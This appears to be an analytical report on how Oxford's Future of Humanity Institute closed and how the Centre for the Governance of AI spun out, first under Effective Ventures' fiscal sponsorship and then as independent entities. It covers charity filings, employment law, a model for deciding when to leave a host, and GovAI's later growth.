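FHI's leaders prepared an alternative of a kind. On 25 March 2020 they incorporated the Future of Humanity Foundation, which became a registered charity on 23 November. The *Future of Humanity Foundation* entry at Companies House, Britain's company register, lists five directors: Bostrom, FHI's operations manager Tanya Singh, the former FHI researcher Nick Beckstead, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, and Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California. According to the Charity Commission's *Future of Humanity Foundation* entry, the charity's purpose was to advance education, partly by supporting FHI and partly by supporting other projects on humanity's long-term prospects.

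The founders may have incorporated the company in response to the "administrative headwinds" that FHI's staff had listed as a threat in 2019. They cannot have been responding to the hiring freeze, which began months after the incorporation.

A job advertisement, *Seeking a CEO for new x-risk funding charity in the UK*, gives the best idea of what the founders wanted. The chief executive would register the organisation as a charity and as a visa sponsor, oversee its grants, recruit staff, and attend several meetings a week in Oxford. British employers need a sponsor licence to hire most workers from abroad. A charity that only made grants would have little use for one, so the founders probably meant the Foundation to employ people itself. It could then have served as a second base for researchers.

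It never reached that size. The Charity Commission reports that the Foundation had an income of £270,351 and spent £72,821 in the year to March 2022. If a researcher cost £60,000 a year with overheads, which is only a guess, the income would have paid for four or five people and the spending for about one. The Foundation told the regulator that it made grants, provided services and sponsored or undertook research, but the register lists no projects. It is also unclear whether anyone took the chief executive's job.

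The Foundation filed those accounts on 31 January 2023 but missed the deadlines for the next two years' accounts. The Charity Commission's *Governance Future of Humanity Foundation* entry shows that its reporting was 850 days overdue by May 2026, two years after the institute it was supposed to support had closed. The Foundation was also not recognised for gift aid, the scheme that lets British charities reclaim tax on donations.

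Nobody seems to have explained publicly why the Foundation did so little. One likely reason is that donors already had other ways to fund FHI. Good Ventures' *Effective Ventures Foundation — Office Space* records that in December 2022 Open Philanthropy recommended £1.5 million for an Oxford office that FHI shared with several other organisations. Open Philanthropy sent the money through Effective Ventures, the charity it also used for a $400,000 grant towards FHI's administration. The $400,000 alone was more than the Foundation's income for a year.

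Another charity, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), had been helping university research groups since 2017. BERI reports providing more than $6 million of support at Berkeley, Oxford, Stanford, MIT and other universities. It buys things such as equipment, software and food that a group would struggle to get through its university. Open Philanthropy funded BERI partly because academic institutions often find it hard to spend money flexibly on support services. GovAI used this route shortly before it left Oxford. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) includes $17,000 for GovAI, paid through BERI, as well as a grant for BERI's collaboration with FHI. Donors who wanted to help FHI from outside the University could therefore use either of two charities that had already done so, and had little need for an untested third.

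But more money might not have saved FHI either. An outside charity can rent an office or pay an assistant, but it cannot appoint anyone to a university post, and the faculty had stopped appointments. The Foundation could have hired FHI's researchers itself as their contracts ran out, but it would then have been building a new institute and would have needed the budget for one.

The Foundation also depended on some of the same people as FHI. Bostrom was its chair and Singh sat on its board, so Singh's departure from FHI and Bostrom's suspension may have weakened both organisations. The Foundation's last accounts date from the same month as Bostrom's apology for his old email, though this may be a coincidence, since the next set was not due for another year. Still, a group that wants a second base as insurance should give it at least one capable person who has no job at the group. BERI had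 its own staff and many partners, so trouble at one institute would not have stopped its work.

### A new host in the same university

A group that moves between departments keeps the same legal employer, but different people act for that employer. The move can solve a problem with a faculty, but not one with the university's general rules. FHI's senior staff discussed a move of this kind, to a college or the Faculty of Physics.

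The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests that the idea was sound. It studies AI governance from both a technical and a policy perspective, and is part of the Oxford Martin School, which gave FHI its first funding. Robert Trager, an international relations specialist, leads it with Michael Osborne, a machine-learning researcher. Osborne was already connected to FHI through a Martin School programme that Sandberg counts among FHI's projects. In that programme, Osborne and Carl Frey estimated that 47% of jobs might be at risk from automation.

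Both directors come from outside philosophy, so FHI would have found it very hard to appoint them. Sandberg describes the Martin School as cutting across Oxford's faculty boundaries, which may be why the Initiative could combine disciplines more easily.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative was already active when FHI closed and did not begin as a refuge for people who lost their jobs there. It was posting news by February 2024 and held a public presentation that March, some weeks before the closure. It may have existed by 17 October 2023, the date Oxford Talks' *Dr Robert Trager* gives for a talk by Trager. The University of Oxford's *Geopolitics of Advanced AI*, which announces that talk, calls him the Initiative's co-director, though someone could have updated the announcement later. The Initiative appears to have been a new programme, not an existing team that changed departments.

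GovAI does, however, have a senior colleague inside the university it left. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's profile *Robert Trager*, Trager is also International Governance Lead at GovAI and a senior research fellow at Oxford's school of government. Oxford would not let Allan Dafoe combine his post with one at DeepMind, but it evidently accepts Trager's roles, presumably because a university worries less about a nonprofit than about an AI company.

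Toby Ord is the clearest case of someone from FHI finding a new place in Oxford. He stayed at FHI until the end, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *AIGI Autumn Newsletter* (2025) lists him as a senior researcher. In his recent essays there, he examines how long AI developers can keep improving their systems by using more computing power. Ord was already a well-known author, so other departments would probably have welcomed him. His move is therefore weak evidence of what would have happened to a junior researcher, or to a team that wanted to stay together.

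In March 2025, according to Good Ventures' *University of Oxford — Oxford AI Governance Initiative*, Open Philanthropy recommended £4,251,555 over four years for a technical programme at the Initiative with postgraduate students, postdoctoral researchers and visiting faculty. By that autumn, seven new DPhil students and two postdoctoral researchers had joined, and the Initiative had taken on more office space. The same funder had made FHI's largest grant, at the same university, much of which FHI never managed to spend. This is good evidence that FHI's difficulties came from its relationship with one faculty, and that Oxford as a whole could host such work.

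It is weaker evidence that the Martin School would have taken in GovAI or FHI in 2021. Fewer people cared about AI governance then, and a department thinking of adopting FHI would surely have asked the philosophers why they wanted it to leave. If a central university rule was behind the refusal of Dafoe's dual appointment, GovAI would still have been subject to it. A new host may also not be permanent, since the Initiative's grant covers only four years.

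### Independence

Independence frees the group from both the department and the university. The group can hire as soon as it has the money, and nobody above it can freeze its fundraising. GovAI had this freedom in 2023, which GovAI (2024) called "our most productive year yet", while FHI still could not hire normally.

A group that becomes independent loses its students' route to a degree and has to do its own administration or pay a fiscal sponsor to do it. It also becomes more vulnerable in some ways, because one large donor may lose interest or the sponsor may get into trouble. However, Oxford's contracts for externally funded staff mostly end when the funding does, so staying at a university may offer less protection during a gap between grants than it seems to.

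### A rule for deciding whether to leave

The previous section compared the cost of moving with a single probability that the host would close. It left out when the closure might come and the chance that the group would also fail outside the host, both of which are easy to add.

Count output in years of the group's normal work, and look *T* years ahead. Let *h* be the chance in any year that the group fails inside its host, and *f* the chance that it fails outside. If the yearly risk is *p*, the chance that the group is still intact in year *t* is (1 − *p*)ᵗ. Adding these chances over all the years gives the number of intact years the group can expect:

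*S*(*p*) = (1 − *p*) + (1 − *p*)² + … + (1 − *p*)ᵀ

Failure does not end all the work, because the survival share *s* continues elsewhere. A group that stays can expect *S*(*h*) years at full output and *T* − *S*(*h*) years at the reduced output *s*. Its total is

*S*(*h*) + *s*(*T* − *S*(*h*)).

The total for a group that leaves has the same form, with *f* in place of *h*, minus the cost of moving, *k*, also in years of output. Subtracting one total from the other gives the rule. The group should leave if

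(1 − *s*)(*S*(*f*) − *S*(*h*)) > *k*.

The second bracket is the number of intact years the group gains by leaving. Each is worth only 1 − *s*, because a share *s* of the work would have continued anyway. The group should leave if the total gain is larger than the cost of the move.

The rule rests on several assumptions:

- An intact group is equally productive inside and outside its host.
- The yearly risks stay constant, and a failed group never re-forms.
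- The survival share is the same wherever the failure happens, and does not change over time.
- The group pays the cost of moving once, and knows roughly what it will be.
- A year of output is worth the same whenever it comes.
- The group either leaves now or never leaves.

Equal productivity is the least realistic of these assumptions for GovAI, which expected to grow faster outside. The last assumption also matters, because a group that can leave next year might be better off waiting for more evidence. The survival share probably does change, since it should rise as more employers enter the field.

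### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a group looks five years ahead, would have an 8% chance of failing each year outside its host, and would lose half a year's output by moving. These numbers are illustrative and do not come from GovAI or any other group. *S*(*f*) is then 3.92, so a group that leaves can expect to be intact for just under four of the five years. The table shows how high the risk of staying must be before leaving is the better choice.

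| Survival share *s* | Break-even yearly risk inside the host, *h* | Chance of failing inside the host within five years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 48% |
| 0.2 | 14% | 52% |
| 0.4 | 16% | 57% |
| 0.6 | 20% | 68% |
| 0.8 | 39% | 92% |

If only 40% of the work would survive a closure, the group should leave once the risk of closure inside the host passes about 16% a year, twice the risk outside. If 80% would survive, it should stay unless the risk inside is above about 39% a year, which makes closure within five years almost certain. If more than about 87% would survive, the group should stay even if it knows its host will close at once, because moving would do more damage than the closure.

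Leaving early gains little if the group's members could easily regroup after a closure. Serious trouble at the host justifies a move only if the group also has something that a closure would destroy, such as a training programme or a team that would scatter. Ten senior researchers with standing offers from other universities could reasonably stay in a failing institute to the end, but a group of early-career people who rely on one another and on a shared programme would have much more reason to worry.

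The formula also puts a value on a second base. Such a charity does not make the host safer, but it may raise the survival share, *s*, by giving people somewhere to go. If the risk inside is 16% a year, a group that stays can expect about 1.9 of the five years to fall after a failure. Raising *s* from 0.4 to 0.6 would be worth 0.2 × 1.9, or about 0.4 years of output. That would justify some months of effort if the charity could employ people when needed. The Future of Humanity Foundation, with one known year of modest spending, probably raised FHI's survival share very little.

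### How a freeze changes the answer

The rule so far treats a group as either intact or closed. A hiring freeze leaves it open but smaller each year, so *S*(*h*) overstates what the group can expect by staying. Multiplying each year's term in *S*(*h*) by the fraction of the group's normal staff who remain that year corrects this.

If the other numbers stay the same but the host is no likelier to close than the outside organisation, *h* is also 8%. Without a freeze, the group would then have no reason to move. With a complete freeze and three-year contracts that run out evenly, as in the earlier example of 40 staff, the group keeps an average of five-sixths of its staff in the first year, half in the second, one-sixth in the third and none after that. Its expected intact years fall from 3.92 to 1.32.

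Leaving now gains 2.6 intact years. If the survival share is 0.4, those years add 1.56 years of output, three times the output lost by moving. If the share is 0.8, they add 0.52 years, just enough to make up for that loss. An indefinite freeze can therefore justify leaving even when nobody expects the host to close.

The result depends heavily on how long the freeze lasts. If the host lifts it after one year and the group fills every vacancy immediately, leaving would have gained 0.09 years of output at a survival share of 0.4. A two-year freeze raises the gain to 0.35, which is less than the output lost in moving, and a three-year freeze raises it to 0.74. Real groups refill their posts slowly, so these figures understate the gain from leaving. At a survival share of 0.8, even the three-year freeze would not justify leaving.

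FHI's freeze lasted more than three years, though it allowed some exceptions and so was milder than the one in this example. A team there in mid-2021 needed to estimate when hiring would resume, and it could at least ask the host for a date. A team whose host will not give a date should plan for a long freeze.

A freeze also prevents growth, but the example assumes that the group would otherwise stay the same size. If the risks inside and outside are equal, a group that expects to produce about 13% more outside over the five years makes up for the half-year lost to moving through that gain alone, whatever its survival share. GovAI was in a young field with willing donors and may well have expected a larger gain. A group that relies on doctoral students might produce less outside, in which case the same calculation would favour staying.

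Waiting for more evidence also does more harm during a freeze. In this example, a group that waits a year loses a third of its staff before it starts to move, perhaps including whoever would have organised the move.

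## Carrying out the separation

GovAI left the University of Oxford for a fiscal sponsor in 2021, then left the sponsor for its own legal entities in 2024. A fiscal sponsor is also a host, so a group that moves to one postpones part of the work of becoming independent.

GovAI's announcements name its sponsor first as the Centre for Effective Altruism and later as Effective Ventures. These are the old and new names of the same charity, according to Effective Ventures Foundation (UK)'s *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2024* (2024). One of the charity's projects now uses the old name. GovAI therefore almost certainly had the same sponsor throughout, under an arrangement that it called temporary in 2021 and that lasted three years.

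| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2021 | GovAI announces that it will leave Oxford |
| 28 October 2021 | GovAI relaunches under its fiscal sponsor |
| 11 November 2022 | FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange linked to one of the sponsor's donors, files for bankruptcy |
| 19 December 2022 | The Charity Commission opens an inquiry into the sponsor |
| November 2023 | The sponsor's trustees decide to release all its projects |
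| First half of 2024 | GovAI hires operations staff to replace the sponsor's services |
| 15 November 2024 | GovAI completes its exit |
| April 2025 | GovAI moves its UK office from Oxford to London |

### Permission and leadership

People can resign from a university without its consent, but they need its consent to keep a university post alongside a new job or to take something the university owns. A group should therefore find out early which of its plans depend on that consent.

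GovAI announced its departure before Oxford had given that consent. If Oxford had refused, the five people from FHI whom GovAI hoped to involve would each have had to choose between a university job and an organisation that did not yet have a board.

A leader can move with the group but can't take along a professorship or formal responsibility for doctoral students. The main danger is that the group loses its leader partway through the separation. This partly happened to GovAI when Dafoe became an adviser instead of a co-leader, and Garfinkel ran it while also heading FHI's AI governance team.

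That arrangement kept him close to his old colleagues and presumably gave him a salary while GovAI was new. It also put him in charge of teams at two organisations that might want the same recruits and donors. Oxford could have ended the arrangement by withdrawing its permission.

Garfinkel also had a lot of administration to do. When GovAI relaunched, it advertised for a chief of staff and said that the director was doing most of the work the new hire would take over. Georg Arndt later took the job. According to GovAI's *Annual Report 2024* (2025), Arndt had been a project manager at FHI and chief executive of the Future of Humanity Foundation, so the Foundation did fill the post it had advertised.

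### The ten people at the relaunch

GovAI listed ten people as its team in October 2021. Fewer of them held Oxford jobs before the separation than the phrase "spun out from the University of Oxford" suggests.

| Person | Role at the relaunch | Connection with Oxford in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Ben Garfinkel | Acting director | Research fellow at FHI, and remained one |
| Allan Dafoe | President | Left his professorship for DeepMind |
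| Markus Anderljung | Head of policy | GovAI's project manager at FHI in 2020; position in October 2021 unclear |
| Joslyn Barnhart | Applied research lead | None known; academic in the United States |
| Alexis Carlier | Head of strategy | At FHI in June |
| Noemi Dreksler | Survey researcher | Unclear |
| Anton Korinek | Economics of AI lead | None known; professor in the United States |
| Anne le Roux | Operations manager | At FHI in June |
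| Robert Trager | Strategic modelling team lead | None known; professor in the United States |
| Eoghan Stafford | Strategic modelling researcher | Unclear |

Of the ten, GovAI described only Garfinkel as holding an Oxford post at the relaunch. In June, it had counted Carlier and le Roux among its "FHI'ers", but that informal term does not prove they had employment contracts. Perhaps five of the ten had recently worked for Oxford, counting these two, Dafoe, Anderljung and Garfinkel, who was still there. Toby Shevlane, also from FHI, was due to join GovAI soon after the relaunch.

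The 2021 separation probably involved only a few employment contracts. The rest of the team could keep working with GovAI from wherever they already were. A group with twenty people on a university's payroll would find the same move much harder.

### Contracts, pensions and visas

In Britain, the Transfer of Undertakings (Protection of Employment) Regulations 2006 (TUPE) apply when one organisation takes over part of another's operations, such as a team, and that part keeps its identity. The new employer must take on the people who work in it. They keep their pay, length of service and most other terms, including the end date of any fixed-term contract.

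The old employer must inform staff representatives about the transfer and consult them if it plans changes that affect staff. It must also give the new employer details of each contract at least 28 days before the transfer. Employees can refuse to transfer, but their jobs then normally end without a right to redundancy pay.

TUPE can cover nonprofits. In *Redmond Stichting v Bartol* (1992), the European Court of Justice held that the directive behind the British rules could apply to a Dutch foundation for drug users that had closed after the city moved its subsidy to another foundation. A research team that moves to a new charity with the same funder's support may be in a similar position, though it would need legal advice on its own facts.

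GovAI's staff seem more likely to have left Oxford one at a time than in a transfer of this kind. FHI still had an AI governance team afterwards, headed by Garfinkel, so the whole unit cannot have moved on one day. People would have resigned or let their contracts run out, then signed new ones. This is quick and requires little from the host, but each person may lose accumulated service and spend some weeks without a salary. The employers also risk a tribunal later deciding that TUPE applied after all.

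Pensions are easy to overlook. Most occupational pension rights do not transfer under TUPE, and a small charity can seldom match a university scheme. GovAI's sponsor contributed to personal pension plans for certain employees, according to Effective Ventures Foundation (UK)'s *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2025* (2025). Staff who expect long university careers may reasonably care more about pension terms than about a hiring freeze.

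Visas can delay an agreed move. Someone on a Skilled Worker visa, the main British work visa, needs a new employer with a sponsor licence and usually has to wait for the government to approve a new application before starting. If staff transfer under TUPE, the new employer takes over the sponsorship, but it must already have a licence or apply for one within 20 working days. Holders of a Global Talent visa can change employers freely. A group should check everyone's visa before it sets a date.

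### Grants, research and data

Oxford counts research grants as its own income, so a departing group cannot simply take unspent money with it. The university and the funder can agree to transfer the balance, or the funder can end the old grant and make a new one. Equipment bought with the grant usually stays unless the university agrees to release it.

A private foundation can decide quickly to support a new organisation. Public research councils generally fund only institutions that meet their eligibility rules, and a new nonprofit may not meet them. So a group with public grants may have to leave a colleague at the host institute to finish the funded project.

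GovAI seems to have relied mostly on new money from private funders. When it relaunched, it thanked Open Philanthropy, the Centre for Emerging Risk Research and Effective Altruism Funds (EA Funds). According to the EA Forum entry on GovAI, by July 2022 it had received nearly $3 million from Open Philanthropy, more than $600,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and more than $170,000 from EA Funds. These funders knew the team and its subject well and had little need for the reassurance of a university affiliation.

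Rights to research are usually less of a problem than grants. In Britain, an employer owns the copyright in what its staff write as part of their jobs, unless they have agreed otherwise. Universities, including Oxford, generally let academics keep the rights to their articles and books, but are more likely to claim software and databases.

Survey data needs particular care, because the university has told respondents how it will use their answers. A researcher who changes jobs cannot simply take identifiable responses along. GovAI had a survey researcher, so it would have needed to settle this for any unpublished data. It is best to ask for a written licence before leaving, while the group and the university still need things from each other.

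### Name, website and premises

GovAI kept its name but lost its status as a centre affiliated with Oxford. A group named after the university would probably have had to change its name. GovAI had a temporary website and a new mailing list by the June announcement. It asked readers to sign up again, perhaps because data protection law makes it awkward to take a university's contact list.

A group that controls its own web address avoids the trouble FHI had in 2022, when it could no longer update its site.

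GovAI stayed in the same Oxford building, Trajan House, alongside FHI, the Global Priorities Institute and the Centre for Effective Altruism. Effective Ventures Foundation (UK) lists Trajan House as its registered office and as premises it shared with the two university institutes. GovAI's staff could therefore change employers without moving offices, though people who give up a university post normally lose the computer accounts and library access that came with it.

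The drawback was that GovAI's office now depended partly on its sponsor, Effective Ventures. Effective Ventures later transferred its leases as it wound down, and its future rent commitments fell from £3.5 million to about £55,000 in the year to June 2025. GovAI moved to London that year, mainly to be closer to policymakers and a larger pool of recruits.

### What the sponsor supplied

The sponsor was already a legal entity with trustees, a payroll and auditors, so GovAI could relaunch less than five months after announcing that it would leave. It would have needed longer to register its own charity, open bank accounts and find trustees willing to take legal responsibility for it.

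Effective Ventures kept a separate fund for each of its projects. GovAI therefore had its own budget, but the charity legally owned the money. In the year to June 2024, GovAI's fund received £2.5 million and spent £2.4 million. Effective Ventures also charged projects for the central services they used, and recorded these charges as a reduction in the projects' income.

GovAI's advisory board could only make recommendations, but one of its five members, Tasha McCauley, was also a trustee of Effective Ventures until March 2024. As a trustee, she could vote on GovAI's affairs but had to act in the interests of the whole charity, not just GovAI.

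### How the FTX collapse affected the sponsor

The charitable foundation of FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's exchange, gave large sums to effective altruist organisations. When FTX filed for bankruptcy, Effective Ventures' UK charity held £3.3 million and $300,000 from FTX and its affiliates, according to the Charity Commission's *Charity Inquiry* (2024). One of the charity's trustees ran the foundation and another was an unpaid adviser to one of its funds.

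The Charity Commission found that the other trustees had acted quickly and diligently to protect the charity, but that the charity had not required new trustees to disclose conflicts of interest until October 2022 and had no dedicated finance team before that year. The Commission's *Accounts and annual returns* also shows that the charity's annual return for the year to June 2022 was 159 days late.

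Zach Robinson took over Effective Ventures' US charity in January 2023. In *EA organizations often underrate experience relative to "intelligence" and "value alignment"* (2024), he recalls that the two Effective Ventures charities had about a dozen projects between them by late 2022. In the middle of that year, their only in-house lawyer had just started and covered all the projects operating in Britain. Some projects had spent money that the FTX Foundation had promised but not yet paid.

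The consequences affected every project, whether or not it had taken money from FTX. For some months, staff needed central approval before speaking publicly about FTX. The charities also introduced stricter checks on donors and kept a list of people whose money no project could accept. The membership of both boards changed completely, so GovAI eventually answered to trustees who had not agreed to take it on.

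GovAI's grants appear to have been safe. Effective Ventures' *EV updates FTX settlement and the future of EV* reports that the charities paid FTX's bankruptcy estate $26.8 million, equal to everything they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022, and that this money came either from FTX or from donors who supported using it for the settlement. An outside law firm's investigation and related work cost more than $750,000 in legal fees, and the crisis took up a great deal of staff time.

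### Why Effective Ventures released its projects

The trustees decided in November 2023 to turn every project into an independent organisation and take on no new ones. Formally, they said only that this would best serve the charity's purposes, but Robinson gives fuller reasons. Most of the projects wanted to leave, and separating them would stop a lawsuit or scandal at one from threatening the others. The projects also disagreed about how much risk to take, since some depended on speaking publicly and others did not, and each needed more attention than a shared board could give.

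Robinson was defending a decision he had helped to carry out, but the reasons are plausible and include admissions of failure. They suggest that FTX's collapse exposed problems that already existed. Robinson believes the boards had begun to discuss reforms before the bankruptcy, though they had done little about them. He also points out that some project leaders still thought they had been right to join, and that outside groups kept asking to join.

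It is unclear whether GovAI was among the projects that asked to leave. It had always planned to become a separate charity, so the trustees' decision mainly set a deadline. Effective Ventures expected the process to take one to two years and wanted its projects to continue afterwards. This was much gentler than the process at FHI, where staff learned in late 2023 that their contracts would end.

Sponsorship let GovAI leave Oxford quickly, but made it depend on an organisation whose other projects and donors it did not control. A group in the same position should agree in writing, when it joins a sponsor, how much notice the sponsor must give and what will happen to the group's money, staff and name. It should also ask how the sponsor handles a crisis in another project, because Effective Ventures had no policy for that in 2022.

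### The 2024 separation

Well before it left Effective Ventures, GovAI began hiring staff, partly to take over work that Effective Ventures had been doing. In the first half of 2024 it recruited a director of operations, Ryan Fugate, and three operations associates. By the end of the year its operations team had more than doubled, though some of this growth would have happened anyway because GovAI was also expanding its research and fellowships.

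It then set up two legal entities, both named in GovAI's *Privacy Policy* (2026). The parent, the Centre for the Governance of AI, Inc., is an American charity with 501(c)(3) status, which exempts it from federal income tax and lets American donors deduct their gifts. It controls a British nonprofit company, the Centre for the Governance of AI.

An American parent suits a group that gets much of its money from American donors. It also avoids a problem at Effective Ventures, which had two independent charities, each with its own board and chief executive. Robinson thought coordinating them took a lot of effort. GovAI's two entities also have separate boards, but if they disagree, the American one has the final say.

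GovAI describes the British entity as a nonprofit company and does not call it a registered charity. If it has no charitable status, British taxpayers cannot get tax relief on direct donations to it. GovAI directs donors to Giving What We Can, a donation platform that also used to be part of Effective Ventures.

The advisory board became a board of directors, legally responsible for the organisation. Dafoe and Ajeya Cotra left then. GovAI did not give a reason, but Dafoe's job at Google DeepMind would have been a conflict of interest for a director of a charity that advises AI companies. McCauley, Toby Ord and Helen Toner stayed. After considering dozens of candidates, GovAI added Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had once dealt with Oxford's philosophy faculty on FHI's behalf.

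In 2021 GovAI hoped for a board on which no one field (industry, policy or academia) had a majority. It did not achieve this, as four of the five directors in early 2025 worked at universities, counting Toner, whose think tank is part of Georgetown University. The British company's board consisted of Ord and two staff members, Anderljung and Paul Harding. GovAI now lists four directors for the American charity, and Ord is no longer among them.

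TUPE would normally apply when a sponsor hands a whole project to a new employer, as seems to have happened here. Effective Ventures has not explained how it moved GovAI's staff. Its average headcount fell from 109 to 68 in the year to June 2025 as GovAI and several other projects left, but it made no redundancy payments that year, which suggests most people kept their jobs.

The financial separation also went smoothly. GovAI's fund held £1.13 million in July 2024 and nothing by June 2025. It spent £1.4 million in that period, presumably nearly all of it before the exit in mid-November. That is about 50% more per month than in the previous year. The accounts do not show how much of this was ordinary spending and how much Effective Ventures passed to the new entities.

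GovAI reported "no disruptions to our programs". It was writing for donors and supporters and had reason to be positive, but it did host more fellows and publish more research in 2024 than in 2023. The separation work continued after the official date, and GovAI expected to spend much of early 2025 building its own operational systems. According to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), it completed its first audit in 2025, replaced its director of operations in June and later hired a general counsel.

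GovAI left about a year after the trustees' decision. Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors, took less than three months. The careers charity 80,000 Hours took about sixteen months, and the Centre for Effective Altruism was still part of Effective Ventures in June 2025. These organisations differed in size and may have started preparing at different times, but it seems sensible to allow a year even with a cooperative sponsor. Effective Ventures let departing projects reuse its policies, and the head of Giving What We Can credited Effective Ventures' staff with helping to set up that project's governance and operations.

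### One-off and lasting costs

GovAI has not published the cost of either separation, but some related figures give an idea of the scale.

| Cost | Type | Available figure |
|---|---|---|
| Legal and other work to set up new entities | One-off | $460,000 grant towards the Centre for Effective Altruism's own exit, with a further grant through the US charity |
| Fitting out a new office | One-off | Part of the roughly 20% of GovAI's 2025 spending that went on facilities and equipment |
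| Annual audit | Lasting | £33,000 for Effective Ventures' UK charity in 2024–25 |
| Central services, including operations staff and rent | Lasting | £6.2 million at Effective Ventures' UK charity in 2023–24, about a quarter of its spending apart from grants |

The $460,000 figure comes from Good Ventures' *Centre for Effective Altruism* (2024) and is roughly 4% or 5% of what the Centre for Effective Altruism had spent through the UK charity in the previous year. GovAI was smaller and may have needed less money, but some legal work costs about the same regardless of an organisation's size.

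GovAI spent about 13% of its $6.07 million budget for 2024, or roughly $790,000, on contract services, including legal costs. Only part of this can have been for the separation, so it is an upper limit on what GovAI paid outside lawyers and contractors for that work. The figure excludes staff time spent on the separation, which GovAI has not estimated.

The ongoing costs of independence matter more for a small group. GovAI had about 20 full-time staff at the start of 2024 and could spread an operations team across several programmes. A group of five would still need accounts, a payroll and a board, and might do better to stay with a sponsor. But a group that leaves also stops paying its sponsor's charges, so independence adds only the difference between those charges and its new costs.

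The example in the previous section assumed that a group loses half a year's output by moving. GovAI probably lost much less when it left its sponsor. Even if all its contract services that year had been for the separation, they would have cost about as much as seven weeks of its total spending. Leaving an unwilling university could easily be more expensive, particularly for a group with many employees there. Still, if the group in the example would lose only a quarter of a year's output, it should leave at a lower level of risk. With a survival share of 0.4, the break-even risk inside the host falls from 16% a year to about 12%.

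## What the Centre for the Governance of AI became after leaving

GovAI relaunched in October 2021 with ten people and $3.8 million raised for the years ahead. In November 2026, its *Team* page listed 60. Most of that growth came after 2023, when governments began to take advanced AI seriously.

### Growth in staff, money and fellows

The table covers the three years for which GovAI's annual reports give comparable figures, starting with GovAI's *Annual Report 2023 + Q1 2024* (2024).

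| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time staff at the end of the year | About 20 | 30 | 40 |
| Spending | $3.9m | $6.07m | $11.9m |
| Fellows on the three-month programme | 24 | 36 | 74 or 81 |
| Applications for the fellowship | 670 | 9,700 | 18,000 |
| Research papers listed | 37 in fifteen months | 29 | 28 |

The annual report gives the number of fellows in 2025 as 74 in Garfinkel's introduction and 81 in the chapter on training. The larger number fits the 125% increase that GovAI reports. The other seven people may have left early or taken part on different terms.

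Spending almost doubled in 2025, while the number of staff grew by only a third. Part of the difference comes from the fellows, who do not seem to be included in the staff count. Each fellow stays for three months, so the increase from 36 fellows to 81 is equivalent to adding about 11 people for a full year. Facilities and equipment also rose from about 10% of the budget in 2024 to 20% in 2025, which accounts for about $1.8 million of the $5.8 million increase. Fitting out the London office was a one-off cost, so the rise in spending overstates how much the group grew.

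The application figures are even harder to interpret. GovAI accepted about one applicant in 28 in 2023 and about one in 220 in 2025. Applications rose fourteenfold in a single year, probably more because of public excitement about AI than because of anything GovAI did, and AI tools may also have made applying easier. Still, the figures suggest that GovAI no longer needed a university's name to attract people.

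The number of papers hardly changed while spending tripled. GovAI called 2025 its most productive research year, but it listed one paper fewer than in 2024, and 8 shorter pieces, down from 20. The 37 papers in the earlier report come to about 30 a year, which is a similar rate. The count treats short papers and long reports alike, and it includes many papers that outsiders led. The research team also grew from 11 to 17 during 2025, and new researchers need time to publish. Even so, much of the new money seems to have gone into training, advice and administration.

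GovAI has expanded most in training. It had 12 fellows in 2022 and planned for about 100 in 2026. It also hosts research scholars for a year at a time, and had 15 in 2025. About 60% of former fellows have a longer-term job in AI governance a year after finishing. If that rate held for all 81 fellows of 2025, they would add almost 50 people to the field, more than FHI employed at its peak.

Some of those people would have found such jobs anyway. When GovAI surveyed its former fellows in 2024, the average respondent thought the programme had brought their career forward by a year and raised their future impact by half. The first estimate is believable, but people can't easily judge how much a programme has raised their own future impact.

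### How much of the original team remains

Four of the ten people from the relaunch are still on the team: Garfinkel, Markus Anderljung, Noemi Dreksler and Robert Trager. Allan Dafoe and Joslyn Barnhart, who both work at Google DeepMind, are now affiliates. Anne le Roux, who helped set up the independent organisation, left for the AI company Anthropic in early 2023. Of the five who had recently worked for Oxford, only Garfinkel and Anderljung remain. This turnover isn't high by the standards of FHI, which extended only a minority of its contracts.

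GovAI has replaced many of those who left with people it trained. Lennart Heim arrived as a fellow with little experience, became a research scholar and then a staff researcher, and within two years was a leading expert on using computing hardware to govern AI. He then left to lead a team at the think tank RAND. John Halstead also began as a research scholar, and by November 2026 he was GovAI's research director.

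GovAI credits Emma Bluemke with turning its fellowship from a cohort of four with little structure into an organised programme. After she left for Anthropic, Valerie Belu took over as manager and the programme more than doubled in size, which suggests that by then it no longer depended on one person's know-how.

In the sense that matters for capacity, the group that left Oxford still exists. It has the same director, a recognisable programme and an unbroken line of people who taught their successors. But most of its present capacity is new, because GovAI is now a 60-person organisation and can have brought only a small part of that capacity from FHI in 2021.

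### From foundational questions to practical advice

In his 2018 research agenda, Dafoe tried to map a field that barely existed. He divided it into three parts, each of which has some counterpart in GovAI's work in 2025.

| Part of the 2018 agenda | A typical question in 2018 | Related work in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Technical landscape | How quickly might AI advance, and how hard will it be to make safe? | Estimating how much AI adds to the risk of a biological attack |
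| Politics of AI | When might states take control of AI companies, or race one another? | Comparing the cost of data centres in the United States and the United Arab Emirates |
| Ideal governance | What institutions would people choose if they could cooperate? | Designing outside reviews of AI companies' safety rules |

The newer questions are narrower, and a particular official or company could act on the answers. A December 2025 report by Luca Righetti, who started GovAI's threat modelling team, is an example. AI companies test whether their models could help someone make a biological weapon, but a government cannot tell from a test score how worried it should be. Righetti used past attacks and expert estimates to turn such results into probabilities.

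In one scenario, AI enables an additional 10% of all science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps them plan an attack. Righetti estimated that the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might then rise from 0.15% to 1%, which would mean about 12,000 extra expected deaths a year. Eleven experts and forecasters who reviewed the report reached similar middle estimates, though all were very uncertain.

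The list of publications that Garfinkel compiled for 2021 opens with seven papers on political science and international relations, including one on how states gain reputations for resolve. Another report drew lessons from the failed attempt to put nuclear weapons under international control after 1945. No title from 2025 deals with the history of arms control or how states bargain in a crisis.

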